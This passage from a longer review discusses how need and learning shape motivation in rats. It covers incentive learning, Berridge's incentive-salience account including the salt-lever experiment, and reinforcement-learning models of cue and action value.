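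Eating the food beforehand, away from the lever, made the rats' pressing sensitive to hunger. A habit could explain an unchanged rate of pressing, but it would not explain this effect. The rats must have used what they had learned about the food when they later decided whether to press.

How often the rats pushed the magazine panel, by contrast, changed with hunger whether or not they had eaten the food in their new state. Rats could therefore visit the magazine more when newly hungry, or less when newly full, without changing how much they pressed the lever.

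Experiments on other needs have given similar results. When Dickinson and Dawson shifted rats from hunger to thirst, the rats favoured the action that had earned sucrose if they had already consumed both outcomes while thirsty. Hendersen and Graham found a comparable effect with heat in 1979. They taught rats in a hot room to avoid a heat lamp, then tested them in a cold room, where the lamp's warmth should have been welcome. The rats kept avoiding the lamp as much as before, and avoided it less only if they had first experienced it in the cold at times when their behaviour did not control it.

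### Thirst, and a choice between two actions

Lopez and colleagues asked whether the same was true of thirst. They alternated days of free water with days of water deprivation, and let each rat drink a flavoured solution of sucrose or maltodextrin. Some rats got the solution only on deprivation days and the others only on free-water days. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the solution while thirsty. Half of them got free access to water before the extinction test.

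Among the rats that were not thirsty at the test, those that had previously drunk the solution when not thirsty pressed at 40% of their rate in the last training session, and those that had drunk it only when thirsty pressed at 107%. The two groups that were thirsty at the test pressed at 66% and 53%. The difference between the 40% group and the other three was statistically reliable. Rats varied a good deal, though, and the 107% group did not differ reliably from the thirsty groups.

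Lopez and Paredes-Olay later tested a change in the opposite direction. Their rats learned to press while they had free access to water, and some were thirsty at the test. Before training and for two days after it, each rat drank the solution either when thirsty or when not thirsty. The experimenters excluded four rats that did not learn to press, which left seven in each group.

| Drank the solution when | State at the test | Presses per minute at the end of training | Pressing in the extinction test |
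|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 6.2 | More than the other three groups |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 4.2 | About the same as rats that were not thirsty |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 5.5 | No reliable change from the earlier drinking |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 5.5 | No reliable change from the earlier drinking |

Thirst increased pressing only in the rats that had already drunk the solution when thirsty. These rats were also pressing fastest at the end of training, before the experimenters changed any rat's thirst, while the thirsty rats that provide the most important comparison were pressing slowest. This makes the result less clear than if the groups had been pressing at equal rates. Lopez and Paredes-Olay adjusted for the rats' earlier rates and found that these rates did not predict pressing in the test, but seven rats per group is a small sample for ruling out such an influence.

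When the lever produced the solution again, both thirsty groups pressed more than the groups that were not thirsty, whatever they had drunk before training. Thirst therefore made the solution more rewarding to both. The difference in extinction seems to have come from whether the rats already knew that thirst had this effect.

All the rats in these experiments had also learned to associate the chamber with the solution. Drinking the solution in a particular state may have changed how strongly the chamber excited them, and so how much they pressed. Both groups of experimenters therefore ran a further experiment in which each rat could choose between two actions.

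In the 1992 version, 24 rats first drank sucrose and maltodextrin solutions, one when thirsty and the other when not thirsty. Then, while thirsty, they learned to press a lever for one solution and pull a chain for the other. By the end of training, they performed the two actions at almost the same rate, about six times a minute. They then had free water before a test in extinction, where they performed the action that had earned the solution they first drank when not thirsty less often than the other action. The chamber had predicted both solutions, so general excitement should have affected both actions equally.

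The 1999 version used two levers, and its rats learned to press them while they had free access to water. Rats that are not thirsty are hard to train with a drink as the reward, so the experimenters first taught them to press for food while hungry. Six of the 16 rats still did not press both levers, which left ten. At the end of training, these rats pressed slightly less on the lever that earned the solution they had drunk when thirsty, an average of 36 presses against 42.4 on the other. When they were tested thirsty and neither lever produced anything, they pressed that lever more than the other. The difference was small, but it lasted through the test.

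The thirsty rats may also have been hungry, because rats deprived of water eat less. The solutions contained sugar or other carbohydrate, so the rats could have learned on thirsty days that the solutions were good food. Lopez and Paredes-Olay think this unlikely, partly because the rats with free water pressed less than the thirsty rats when the solution was available again. In either case, the rats had to drink the solution in the relevant state before that state affected what they did.

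### Pleasure and disgust as the source of value

In *Hedonics*, their chapter in *Pleasures of the Brain*, Dickinson and Balleine propose that an animal learns an outcome's value from how it feels when consuming that outcome. They illustrate this with an experience Dickinson had on holiday in Palermo. He was thirsty, came across a market square with watermelon stalls, and ate his first watermelon, which he found delicious. That evening he drank too much red wine and was very sick.

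He was thirsty again within a few days and walked back to the square for more watermelon. He felt briefly nauseous when he saw the slices on the stalls, but he remembered how good the fruit had been and ate some anyway. It was disgusting, and he has not knowingly eaten any since. He learned later, as a psychology student, that a new flavour can become repulsive after a single bout of sickness, even when something else caused the sickness and it began more than an hour after the flavour was tasted. Wine was already familiar to him, so he developed an aversion to the watermelon instead.

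Dickinson must have acquired the aversion on the night he was sick, yet he still walked back to the square. His walk corresponds to the rat's lever pressing, because he was acting on his knowledge of where to get watermelon and on the value he had learned for it when thirsty. His nausea at the sight of the slices corresponds more closely to what happened at the magazine panel, because it came before he tasted the fruit again, when he saw something that had previously come just before eating it. He stopped wanting watermelon once he had tasted it and felt disgusted.

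Memories of a holiday are weak evidence, as Dickinson and Balleine acknowledge, but the explanation can be tested in rats. If rats revalue sucrose because tasting it makes them feel sick, a drug that prevents the sickness should also prevent the revaluation. Balleine and colleagues tested this with ondansetron, which reduces nausea. They gave rats an aversion to sucrose, then let them taste it again, some with the drug and some without. The rats given the drug later pressed the lever more readily than the others.

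Increasing the pleasure of food raised its value. Midazolam, a benzodiazepine sedative, makes rats show more of the mouth movements that usually accompany a pleasant taste. Balleine and colleagues trained rats that were not short of food to press for something palatable, then let some of them eat it under the drug. In an extinction test, these rats pressed more than rats that had not eaten it under the drug. Their bodily need for food had not changed, so a stronger pleasant reaction was apparently enough to produce the effect.

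Ondansetron helped preserve the value of sucrose if the rats had it when they tasted the solution again, but it made no difference if they had it only when they were pressing the lever. Dickinson and Balleine take this to mean that an animal needs the feeling to learn the value, but not to act on it. They contrast this with Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that bodily feelings guide a decision while someone is making it. If a rat decided not to press because thinking of sucrose made it feel sick, an anti-nausea drug should have affected its decision at the lever.

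Dickinson and Balleine go further and claim that the feeling has to be conscious. They describe behaviour as the product of a reflex system and a cognitive system. Hunger, salt deficiency and sickness act directly on the reflex system but not on the cognitive system, which works with beliefs and desires. On their account, conscious pleasure or disgust connects the two, because the animal experiences the feeling together with the food that caused it.

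The drug experiments do not establish that animals learn value through conscious feeling. They show that changing a rat's reaction to a taste changes the value it learns, which would also happen if the rat learned from the reaction unconsciously. Dickinson and Balleine accept that an unconscious way of passing the information between the systems could have evolved. They believe that the information passes through conscious feeling instead, but they call the process that turns a reaction into a feeling mysterious. Animals could learn value from their reactions even if the claim about consciousness is wrong.

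### Whether hunger is itself a desire

The experiments have also interested philosophers, because they suggest that needing something and wanting it do not always go together. In the slides for a lecture called *Preference vs Aversion*, Stephen Butterfill considers the explanation "I ate your dinner because I was hungry". He thinks that hunger is less directly connected to the action than this explanation suggests, because hunger does not determine how much value someone places on a particular food.

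Butterfill sets out the argument as two premises in *Two Kinds of Motivational State*. The first is that poisoning directly influences only primary motivational states, including, he says, disgust. The second is that these states directly influence only stimulus-driven actions, roughly those an animal performs because a stimulus is present. Poisoning can therefore reduce the rat's visits to the magazine at once if it goes there because it sees the magazine. But if the rat presses the lever because it expects and values sucrose, poisoning should not affect its pressing until it has revised that value.

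The argument depends on the assumption that pressing was goal-directed, which the effect of re-tasting supports. It also depends on a broad definition of "stimulus-driven", because the magazine must have brought sucrose to mind in some way for an aversion to sucrose to make the rat visit it less. In his written notes, also called *Preference vs Aversion*, Butterfill classes actions based on stimulus-stimulus links as stimulus-driven, along with reflexes and habits. He says he did not find exactly this distinction in the textbooks, and proposes it as one he believes is implicit in Dickinson and Balleine's work.

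If needs and preferences are separate, something has to explain why they usually agree. Butterfill calls this an interface problem. Eating often depends on both, since a rat must press the lever to produce the food and then go to the magazine to collect it. According to Dickinson and Balleine's theory, needs and preferences usually agree because the rat learns to prefer what it needs through the pleasure of eating it while hungry. The theory also predicts that they will not agree for outcomes the animal has never consumed in its present state.

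In *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017), Patrick Butlin argues that a good theory of desire should distinguish desires from basic drives such as the drive for food. One of his reasons is that the incentive-learning experiments show desires and drives influencing action in different ways. He considers this distinction an advantage of his account over that of Timothy Schroeder, another philosopher who bases his theory of desire on neuroscience.

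In *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, Matthen takes the opposite view, that hunger is a desire to eat that does not derive from any other desire. He argues that hunger feels very much like such a desire, and that a desire is well suited to keeping the body supplied with energy. The rat experiments do not clearly refute him, because they measured how much rats valued a particular food, and a hungry rat might want to eat without knowing that the food from the lever would satisfy it. They are stronger evidence against the idea that a desire to eat automatically becomes a desire for every food the animal knows how to get.

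## The view that a cue's pull is recomputed from the present need

Hunger made Balleine's rats push the magazine panel more, even before they had tasted the food while hungry. To explain such changes, Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues propose that the brain recomputes a cue's pull each time the animal meets the cue, using what the animal has learned and the current state of its body.

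### From drives to incentives

Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, traces the idea to the failures of drive theory. Many drive theorists thought hunger was an unpleasant state that drove animals to act, and that food was rewarding because it ended that state. But relieving a need proved a weak reward. Hungry rats ran to a place where they could drink milk, but walked slowly to one where they received it directly into the stomach. Dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and became obese.

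Need also turned out to be a weak motivator without a goal. Rats do not usually eat more in a place where they have often been hungry. But if they have eaten with a cue present while hungry, the cue can later make them eat even when they are full. The second result supports the importance of cues, but it also shows that a cue can keep some of its pull after the need has gone.

In the 1970s, Dalbir Bindra proposed that a cue takes on some of the motivational properties of the outcome it predicts. Psychologists already knew that food is more pleasant to a hungry animal and warmth to a cold one, an effect called alliesthesia. In the 1980s, Frederick Toates extended Bindra's idea by suggesting that the appeal of learned cues changes with bodily need in the same way. On this view, hunger mainly makes food and its cues more attractive.

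Berridge and Terry Robinson built on these ideas in a 1993 theory of drug craving, which attributed incentive salience to brain systems that use dopamine. Incentive salience can speed up an animal's actions, as cues do in two-process theory, but it also makes the cue itself attractive, so an animal may approach and nibble a piece of metal that serves as a cue.

### "Wanting", liking and prediction

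Berridge distinguishes "wanting" from liking, the pleasure of consuming the outcome. He and his colleagues measure liking in rats by their reactions to tastes. A rat sticks out its tongue and licks its paws after a pleasant taste, and gapes and shakes its head after a nasty one. Stimulating small areas of the brain with opioids or some other chemicals can double or triple the reactions that indicate liking, but dopamine does not have this effect. Injecting amphetamine to release dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, makes rats work harder for a reward while its cue is present. Their effort falls within about a minute of the cue ending, although dopamine remains high.

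People usually "want" what they also want in the ordinary sense. But in addiction, according to Berridge, a cue can trigger an urge for a drug that the person neither expects to enjoy nor wishes to take.

"Wanting" is harder to separate from prediction, because a cue that predicts an outcome well is usually also attractive. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which rats received two cues in a row, followed by sucrose. The first cue gives the most new information, because it predicts the rest of the sequence. The second comes just before the sucrose and should be more "wanted", while liking should peak when the sucrose arrives. The rats did poke their noses into the sucrose dish much more during the second cue than during the first.

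The experimenters gave some of the rats repeated large doses of amphetamine, which makes dopamine systems more reactive for a long time. A month later, they recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. Both the earlier drug treatment and a new dose of amphetamine selectively strengthened the response to the second cue. If the drug had amplified prediction or pleasure, the response to the first cue or to the sucrose should have grown most.

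### A lever that predicted a disgusting taste

If the brain recomputes a cue's pull from the present need, a need that the animal has never had before should be able to make a repulsive cue attractive at once. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with salt. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson of the 1993 theory.)

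The experiment used 12 female rats, each with a thin tube into its mouth so that the experimenters could deliver solutions a rat would not usually drink. A metal lever came out of the wall together with a sound, such as a tone, and the rat then received a squirt of 9% sodium chloride solution, three times as salty as seawater. A second lever came out of the opposite wall with a different sound, such as white noise, before a squirt of 17% sucrose solution. A third lever predicted nothing. The solutions arrived whatever the rats did, so the levers were purely Pavlovian cues.

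Over at least 50 pairings of levers and solutions, the rats learned to approach and nibble the sucrose lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. One night, the experimenters injected them with furosemide, which makes the body lose sodium, and the hormone deoxycorticosterone. Together, these drugs imitate the signals the brain receives when the body lacks sodium and produce a strong appetite for salt by the next day.

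On that day, the levers at first appeared with no solution, so the rats saw them before tasting salt in their new state. The experimenters filmed the rats and scored their behaviour in slow motion, counting approaches, sniffs and nibbles and subtracting signs of avoidance. Within a few seconds of the salt lever's first appearance, the rats approached, grasped, sniffed and nibbled it. They pushed it down over ten times more than on any earlier day. One rat went to the slot in the wall before the lever came out.

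The change was specific to the salt lever. The rats approached the sucrose lever about as much as before and still largely ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Towards the end of the salt lever's presentations, more than 80% of the rats also made the mouth movements that rats make when they like a taste, although their mouths were empty.

Later that day, the experimenters again gave the rats the salt solution after the lever. The rats now made about 40 times as many pleasant reactions to it as on any earlier day, and fewer than half as many disgusted ones. But tasting the salt did not make the lever any more attractive. If the lever's pull had depended on learning how good salt now tasted, that pull should have grown over these trials.

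Five days after the salt appetite test, when the rats' sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever had lost much of its attraction and they partly went back to avoiding it. Robinson and Berridge point out that the rats had not tasted the 9% solution since the day they were depleted. But they had a 3% salt solution to drink in their cages while they recovered, so they could have learned that salt became less pleasant as the need passed. The return to avoidance is therefore weaker evidence for recomputation than their first encounter with the lever while depleted.

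### What happened in the brain

Robinson and Berridge then looked for Fos, a protein that neurons produce after being active, in the brains of 21 other rats. Some rats with a salt appetite were shown the salt lever, some were not shown it, and some tasted salt. The remaining rats were in a normal state.

Rats that encountered the lever with a salt appetite had far more Fos in the nucleus accumbens than the normal rats did. The largest increase, of 1,700%, was in the front part of a subregion called the medial shell. Fos also rose by over 600% in the front of the ventral pallidum and by over 450% in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons. It more than tripled in the orbitofrontal cortex, but that difference was not statistically reliable.

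The hormones of salt deficiency can activate some of these regions by themselves, so the rats that had the appetite without the lever are an important comparison. The review *Signal Transduction of Mineralocorticoid and Angiotensin II Receptors* describes increased Fos in the nucleus accumbens and ventral tegmental area after an injection of angiotensin II, one of those hormones. In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, the appetite alone raised Fos less, and in fewer regions, than the appetite and the lever together.

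These results fit the idea that "wanting" depends on the combination of cue and need, but they do not show that the neural activity caused the rats to approach. Rats that find a lever attractive also move about and chew more, and this could have activated some of these neurons.

### The arithmetic of need

Zhang and colleagues had already put the theory into an equation. They start from a standard model of learning, in which the learned value of a cue is the reward it signals now plus a discounted value for what comes later. They then let the present need change the first part:

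incentive salience = (reward, adjusted by κ) + γ × (learned value of what comes next)

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Kappa (κ) is a positive number that represents the bodily state. It is 1 if the state is the same as during learning, above 1 if the need has grown, and below 1 if the need has shrunk.

In the simplest version, the adjustment multiplies the reward by κ. Suppose sucrose is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and amphetamine raises κ from 1 to 2. In the experiment with two cues, no reward directly follows the first cue, so κ has nothing to multiply there and the cue's pull stays at 0.9. The second cue comes immediately before the sucrose, so its pull doubles from 1 to 2.

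Multiplication cannot account for the salt lever, however, because a negative value multiplied by a positive κ is still negative. A growing need for salt would even make the lever more repulsive, since a κ above 1 makes a negative value more negative. Shrinking κ towards zero could remove the repulsion but not produce attraction.

Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second version, reward + log κ. Their simulations give a fully learned unpleasant outcome a value of −1.3, which leads to these results with natural logarithms:

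| κ | Multiplied: κ × (−1.3) | Added: −1.3 + log κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.13 | −3.60 |
| 1 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 | −2.6 | −0.61 |
| 5 | −6.5 | +0.31 |

With addition, the cue becomes attractive once κ exceeds about 3.7. The learned value stays at −1.3, so the cue should become repulsive again as soon as κ returns to 1.

One could also reverse the sign by letting κ be negative, but this would also reverse the order of preference. Suppose a moderately salty solution is worth −0.5 and a very salty one −1.3. Multiplying both by −1 makes the very salty solution better. Adding 1.61, the logarithm of 5, to both instead gives 1.11 and 0.31, so the moderate solution remains better. According to *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models* (Smith and Read, 2018), this order agrees with the data, because salt-depleted rats still preferred the moderate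 solution.

When Zhang and colleagues published the model, their evidence came mainly from neurons. In an experiment much like the later lever one, but with tones as cues, neurons in the ventral pallidum had responded strongly to the sucrose tone and not to the salt tone. Once the rats were short of sodium, the salt tone produced at least as much firing as the sucrose tone, even before the rats tasted salt again. Because a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero, Zhang and colleagues allowed that the cue might have gone from neutral to "wanted", which multiplication would be enough to explain. The 2013 lever experiment makes this harder to maintain, because the rats backed away from the lever at first, so their cue was plainly repulsive before it became attractive.

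The model describes these results better than it predicts them, because one has to know whether a value changed sign before choosing the equation. Multiplication applies when the sign stays the same, and addition when it changes. The model also needs a separate κ for each need, or a lack of salt would make every cue more attractive. A cue's value alone doesn't determine which κ applies. A lever that predicted bitter quinine could also have a value of −1.3, but salt appetite should not make it attractive. To apply the right κ, the rat must remember which lever predicts a salty taste.

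Robinson and Berridge accept this and say the computation draws on a sensory memory of saltiness. The rat has a kind of model of the world, a point Peter Dayan and Berridge later used to classify Pavlovian learning. But the model includes how salt tastes and no record of salt ever having been good.

### One solution with two values

Smith and Read think that multiplication is sufficient if an outcome can have more than one feature. On their account, the cue lets the rat taste the solution again in imagination, and different needs weigh different features of it. A very salty solution could supply sodium, which is good for a depleted rat, and also raise the level of salt in the blood dangerously, which is bad. In their main example:

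value = need for sodium × sodium supplied + 2 × harm from excess salt

The moderate solution supplies 0.5 units of sodium and does no harm. The strong solution supplies 1 unit and has a harm of −1. If the need for sodium is 1, the moderate solution is worth 0.5 and the strong one −1. If the need rises to 3, they are worth 1.5 and 1, so the strong solution becomes attractive but is still worth less than the moderate one. If a rat has had too much salt and its need is −1, they are worth −0.5 and −3.

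This removes the arbitrary switch between equations and suggests why a rat might hesitate over a solution that is good in one way and bad in another. But in this example the order of preference reverses if the need goes above 4, and the data show no such reversal. Smith and Read reply that a living body probably cannot reach such an extreme need. They also chose the numbers to produce the known pattern, so until someone measures the features separately, their model has the same weakness as the one it is meant to replace.

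Other modellers calculate the effect of need from how far the body is from its ideal state. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* does this for salt by adding a measure of this distance to an ordinary reward-learning model.

### Could the rats have learned to like the lever?

The switch would be less remarkable if the rats had been short of salt before and had learned then that salt was good. This is unlikely, because ordinary laboratory food contains more than enough sodium. Even a rat with that experience would have known this lever only as a signal for a disgusting taste, so at the first encounter it would still have had to combine what it knew about salt with what it had learned about the lever.

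A more serious possibility is that the rats generalised from the sucrose lever. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that experience with sucrose may have helped by teaching the rats that a metal lever can be worth approaching. They reply that the rats did not start to approach the third lever, as they should have if salt appetite had made levers attractive in general.

That comparison could be more exact, because nothing had ever followed the third lever, while a squirt of fluid into the mouth had followed both the salt and sucrose levers. A rat that had lost a lot of sodium and water overnight might have become more willing to approach any sign of fluid, and the sucrose lever may already have attracted it as strongly as a lever could. A lever paired with quinine would test this. If depleted rats kept avoiding it while they approached the salt lever, neither a general interest in fluids nor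 a general loss of disgust could explain the result.

Generalisation from levers probably does not explain the whole effect, given earlier experiments with other cues. Rats that had tasted almond or banana flavouring mixed with salt later drank more of the flavour when they were short of sodium. In similar experiments, sodium-depleted rats sought out bitter or sour solutions without salt that they had previously tasted with it, although they had not yet tasted salt while depleted.

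### Salt and other needs

Sodium appetite is unusually well suited to an instant change in a cue's pull. Rats seem to recognize salt innately, and particular hormones signal sodium deficiency. Experimenters can also create the need for the first time in an animal's life, which would be hard to do with hunger, since every rat has been hungry and has eaten.

The reversal from disgust to pleasure may be rare. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salt reduced the activity of dopamine neurons below its usual level in normal rats, but produced larger peaks of activity than sucrose did in sodium-depleted rats. The researchers knew of no other food that can act as either a punishment or a reward depending on the body's needs.

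Temperature might be a comparable case outside food, because warmth is pleasant in the cold and unpleasant in the heat. Hendersen and Graham's rats had to feel the heat lamp in a cold room before they stopped working to avoid it, but that experiment tested an instrumental action rather than a response to a cue. Berridge's theory predicts that if a light had signalled the lamp's warmth regardless of what the rats did, they would have approached the light as soon as they were cold.

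For hunger and thirst, the evidence mostly concerns changes in the strength of a cue's pull, as in Dickinson and Dawson's experiment with sucrose and pellet cues, and the multiplicative equation can account for these. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, published in December 2025, adds brain recordings from eleven mice that learned one cue for food and another for water. The experimenters deprived them of food or water on alternating days. When the mice were thirsty, the peak response of their dopamine neurons was 8.4 to the water cue and 4.4 to the food cue, in units of the signal's normal variation. When they were hungry, it was 4.6 to the water cue and 7.6 to the food cue.

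Needing an outcome therefore almost doubled the response to its cue. However, the cue for the other outcome still produced a clear response, and the mice had been tested in both states on alternating days. They could have learned what each cue was worth in each state, so the experiment does not show that need changes a cue's effect the first time an animal encounters the cue in that state.

Other recordings suggest that dopamine signals sometimes change only after new experience. *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner* reports that after animals had their fill of one reward, dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens soon came to reflect the new values of the cues and rewards, but it attributes the change to what the animals experienced after the satiation.

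Even experiments with salt have produced a conflicting result. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* compares the additive equation's predictions with recordings by Cone and colleagues, who trained some rats on a salt cue while their sodium was in normal balance and others while they were sodium-depleted. The dopamine response to the cue depended on the rats' state at the test only if they had been trained while depleted. In rats trained in normal balance, it stayed close to its resting level in either state. The equation predicts a larger response in rats depleted at the test, however they were trained.

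Cone's recordings cast doubt on the idea that dopamine neurons carry the recomputed pull of the cue, although they do not contradict the behavior Robinson and Berridge observed in their rats. The extra Fos in the ventral tegmental area shows that neurons there had been active, but not that they responded each time the lever appeared. The pull might instead arise downstream, in the nucleus accumbens or the ventral pallidum, where neurons responded to a salt cue before the rats had tasted salt in their new state.

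Berridge thinks salt appetite's dependence on a cue may also explain why some people who lack salt for the first time report feeling slightly ill without craving it. Once they encounter salt or something that reminds them of it, the appetite can become so intense that they want to eat salt by the handful.

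## The reinforcement-learning view

Zhang and colleagues took the learned values in their equation from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science that studies how a program can learn from reward which actions to take. Many psychologists and neuroscientists use its methods as a theory of animal learning. On this view, an animal learns how much reward to expect and acts on that expectation in two ways. In Pavlovian control, the expectation triggers a fixed response, so an animal that expects food approaches whatever signals the food. Instrumental control selects whichever action has produced the most reward.

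A fixed response does not adjust to its consequences, but approaching signs of food nearly always helps an animal eat. An animal born with this tendency does not have to discover it by trying every movement it can make. The tendency does harm only in unusual situations, such as when a peck cancels the delivery of grain.

### Values and errors

In reinforcement learning, a state is the situation an animal is in, such as a chamber with a tone playing, rather than a bodily need. The value of a state is the total reward the animal can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. An action value is the total the animal can expect if it starts by taking a particular action in that state, such as pressing a lever.

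The animal learns these values by comparing what it expected with what it got and what it now expects:

temporal-difference error = reward + γ × value of the new state − value of the old state

Suppose a tone comes just before a pellet worth 1, and each time the rat corrects its estimate of the tone's value by a fifth of the error. The estimate starts at 0, so the first error is 1 and the estimate rises to 0.2. The next error is 0.8, which raises the estimate to 0.36, and it continues towards 1. If a light then comes before the tone, the light gains value from the tone, even if the pellet doesn't directly follow the light.

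Short bursts of activity in dopamine neurons closely resemble this error. In the actor-critic, a common version of the theory, the same error also trains the choice of action. If the outcome of a press is better than expected, the rat becomes more likely to press again.

### Stored and computed values

A value of 0.36 for the tone contains no information about pellets, their taste or the rat's hunger. Theorists call such a stored number a cached value and this kind of learning model-free. In model-based evaluation, the rat instead learns what leads to what, for example that pressing yields pellets, and works out the value of pressing when it has to decide.

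If a rat learned its values when hungry and is now full, a cached value stays high until new experience lowers it, but a computed value can fall at once if the rat can work out what pellets are worth when it is full.

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that animals evaluate actions in both ways, with cached values producing habits and computed values producing goal-directed actions. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, explain why one brain might use both. An animal can learn a model from little experience, but using it to look many steps ahead takes a lot of computation. Cached values are available immediately, but the animal learns them slowly because it bases its early estimates on other poor estimates.

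### What a standard learner misses

Dayan had already argued in *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2001) that a standard actor-critic learner could not reproduce several known effects of motivation, including Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. Such a learner chooses between actions, but nothing in it determines how fast or forcefully the animal acts. It therefore doesn't explain why a rat presses a lever faster during a cue for a different food, though Dayan allowed that an extended version could.

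Another was that rats lacking sodium for the first time immediately prefer a flavour they have previously tasted with salt. Even if a programmer included the lack of sodium in the learner's description of its situation, the learner would never have been in that situation before, so it would need new experience to learn the flavour's value.

Dayan also considered a 1995 experiment in which Balleine and others trained hungry rats to perform two actions in sequence for food pellets. They then fed some of the rats until full and tested all of them in extinction. The full rats performed the first action as often as the hungry rats did, but the second less often. Rats that had eaten a few of the pellets while full, away from the apparatus, also performed the first action less often. If the rats had relied on values cached when they were hungry, neither change should have occurred until they performed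 the actions again and found the pellets less rewarding.

Dayan's solution gives the value of a state two sources, the ordinary learned value and a hard-wired evaluator that responds to an outcome according to the animal's present need. A cue can engage this evaluator by bringing the outcome to mind, so a change in need changes the cue's value without further learning. In Dayan's simulations, the hard-wired part contributes more when the outcome follows the cue sooner. This would explain why being full reduced the second action, which came just before the pellets, but not the first. The resulting temporal-difference error also sets the vigour of habits, so cues can speed them up.

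To choose between actions, the animal uses their advantages:

advantage of an action = value of the action − value of the state

Suppose pressing is worth 0.8 and rearing against the wall is worth 0, and the rat does each half the time. The state is worth 0.4, so pressing has an advantage of 0.4 and rearing −0.4. As the rat comes to press every time, the value of the state rises to 0.8 and the advantage of pressing falls to 0. Dayan treats this as the start of a habit, because the value of the state now accounts for everything the rat expects.

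To explain incentive learning, he makes part of the advantage depend on a learned prediction of where an action leads. If the rat finds pellets less valuable when it is full, the advantage of an action that leads to pellets falls. In his simulations, this effect appears only in the middle of training, before the habit has formed.

Dayan's model therefore implies that need should affect a long-practised action directly, as it affects Pavlovian responses. In *The Effects of Motivation on Extensively Trained Behavior*, Niv, Dayan and Joel tested how need affects such actions in rats trained for 15 sessions to press a lever on an interval schedule. In one experiment, 13 hungry rats learned to press for sucrose solution, and the experimenters then made seven of them thirsty instead. The solution relieves both needs, and hungry and thirsty rats drank similar amounts of it, but the thirsty rats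 pressed less in extinction.

In the other experiment, rats with free access to food and water learned to press for sucrose solution or dry sucrose pellets. Making them thirsty led them to drink more of the solution but did not change how much they pressed for either outcome.

If thirst had acted through the value of the predicted outcome, it should have increased pressing for the solution. Niv and colleagues concluded that need had a general energising effect, like Hull's drive, and that any change of need also weakened the habit by making the test less like training. They had deliberately reduced the chamber's Pavlovian influence beforehand by leaving the rats in it without the lever or sucrose, so the result does not rule out need acting through the surroundings. But it does not support the idea that a habit itself responds to whether its outcome is useful.

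### Why a cue's value might be computed

By 2014, theorists had studied cached and computed action values in detail, but they usually assumed that Pavlovian values were cached. Dayan and Berridge argued that each kind of learning can use either kind of evaluation:

| | Model-free: stored value | Model-based: value computed from a predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | A habit persists after its outcome loses its worth | A goal-directed action may change only after the animal tastes the outcome again |
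| Pavlovian | A cue keeps its learned value until new experience changes it | A cue's value can change at once with need |

The main reason for adding model-based Pavlovian evaluation was that rats approached the salt lever as soon as they lacked sodium, although the lever's cached value was negative. Remembering that the lever predicted salt would not have been enough, because the rat's brain somehow also had to work out what salt would be worth in a bodily state the rat had never experienced.

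In Dayan and Berridge's equations, the reward from an outcome depends on both the outcome and the animal's motivational state. To value a cue, the animal adds up the rewards likely to follow, calculating each from its present state. Dayan and Berridge acknowledged that nobody had yet proposed a full procedure by which the brain could do this.

Dayan and Berridge make a similar criticism of Zhang and colleagues' equation, which Berridge had helped to develop. The equation describes how κ changes a cue's pull, but not how the brain produces the change. To use it, an animal has to separate the immediate reward from the value of everything later and know which situation comes next. A single cached value contains neither piece of information. They therefore describe the equation as a compromise, in which the animal looks one step ahead and uses stored values beyond that. Chess programs similarly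 search a few moves ahead and then estimate the value of the resulting position.

An animal can revalue what it has learned without anything as elaborate as planning. Rats without a neocortex, the outer part of the brain most associated with reasoning, can still revalue what they learned about salt when they run short of it. The simplest explanation requires only a stimulus-stimulus link between the cue and the outcome, so that the brain evaluates the cue partly as it would the outcome.

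Some cues still influence behavior after the outcome they predict loses its value. In a 2004 experiment by Holland, devaluing a food reduced rats' visits to the food magazine during its cue, but the cue still increased the action that had earned that food. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the prediction guiding the action had become less specific, so the cue made the rats expect something like "tasty food" instead of a particular taste.

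The suggestion is hard to test because a cached value could explain the same result. Dayan and Berridge propose comparing the effects of cues under hunger and thirst. Even a vague expectation of food should matter more to a hungry rat than to a thirsty one, whereas a cached value would be the same for both.

### When the two systems disagree

Pavlovian and instrumental control usually favour the same action, so experimenters have to create situations in which the two conflict. Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues did this in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* (2012), with 47 people playing for money. On each trial, a player saw one of four abstract pictures, then a circle on one side of the screen. The player could press a key to indicate the side ("go") or do nothing ("no-go").

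Players had 60 trials with each picture to learn which response was better. For two of the pictures, the correct response won £1 on 80% of trials and the wrong one on 20%. The correct response was to press for one of these pictures and to do nothing for the other. The other two pictures followed the same pattern, except that players avoided losing £1 instead of winning it.

Players learned to press more successfully when they could win money than when they could only avoid losing it. When they had to do nothing, they did better if they were avoiding a loss. *Acute stress selectively impairs learning to act*, published in 2016, found the same interaction and gives the percentage of correct responses:

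| Correct response | To win money | To avoid losing money |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 87.6% | 77.0% |
| Do nothing | 58.3% | 77.8% |

A general liking for pressing would have made doing nothing harder whether money was to be won or lost, so it cannot explain the whole pattern. Of the six models that Guitart-Masip and colleagues compared, the best gave the two responses these scores:

score for go = action value of go + *b* + π × state value

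score for no-go = action value of no-go

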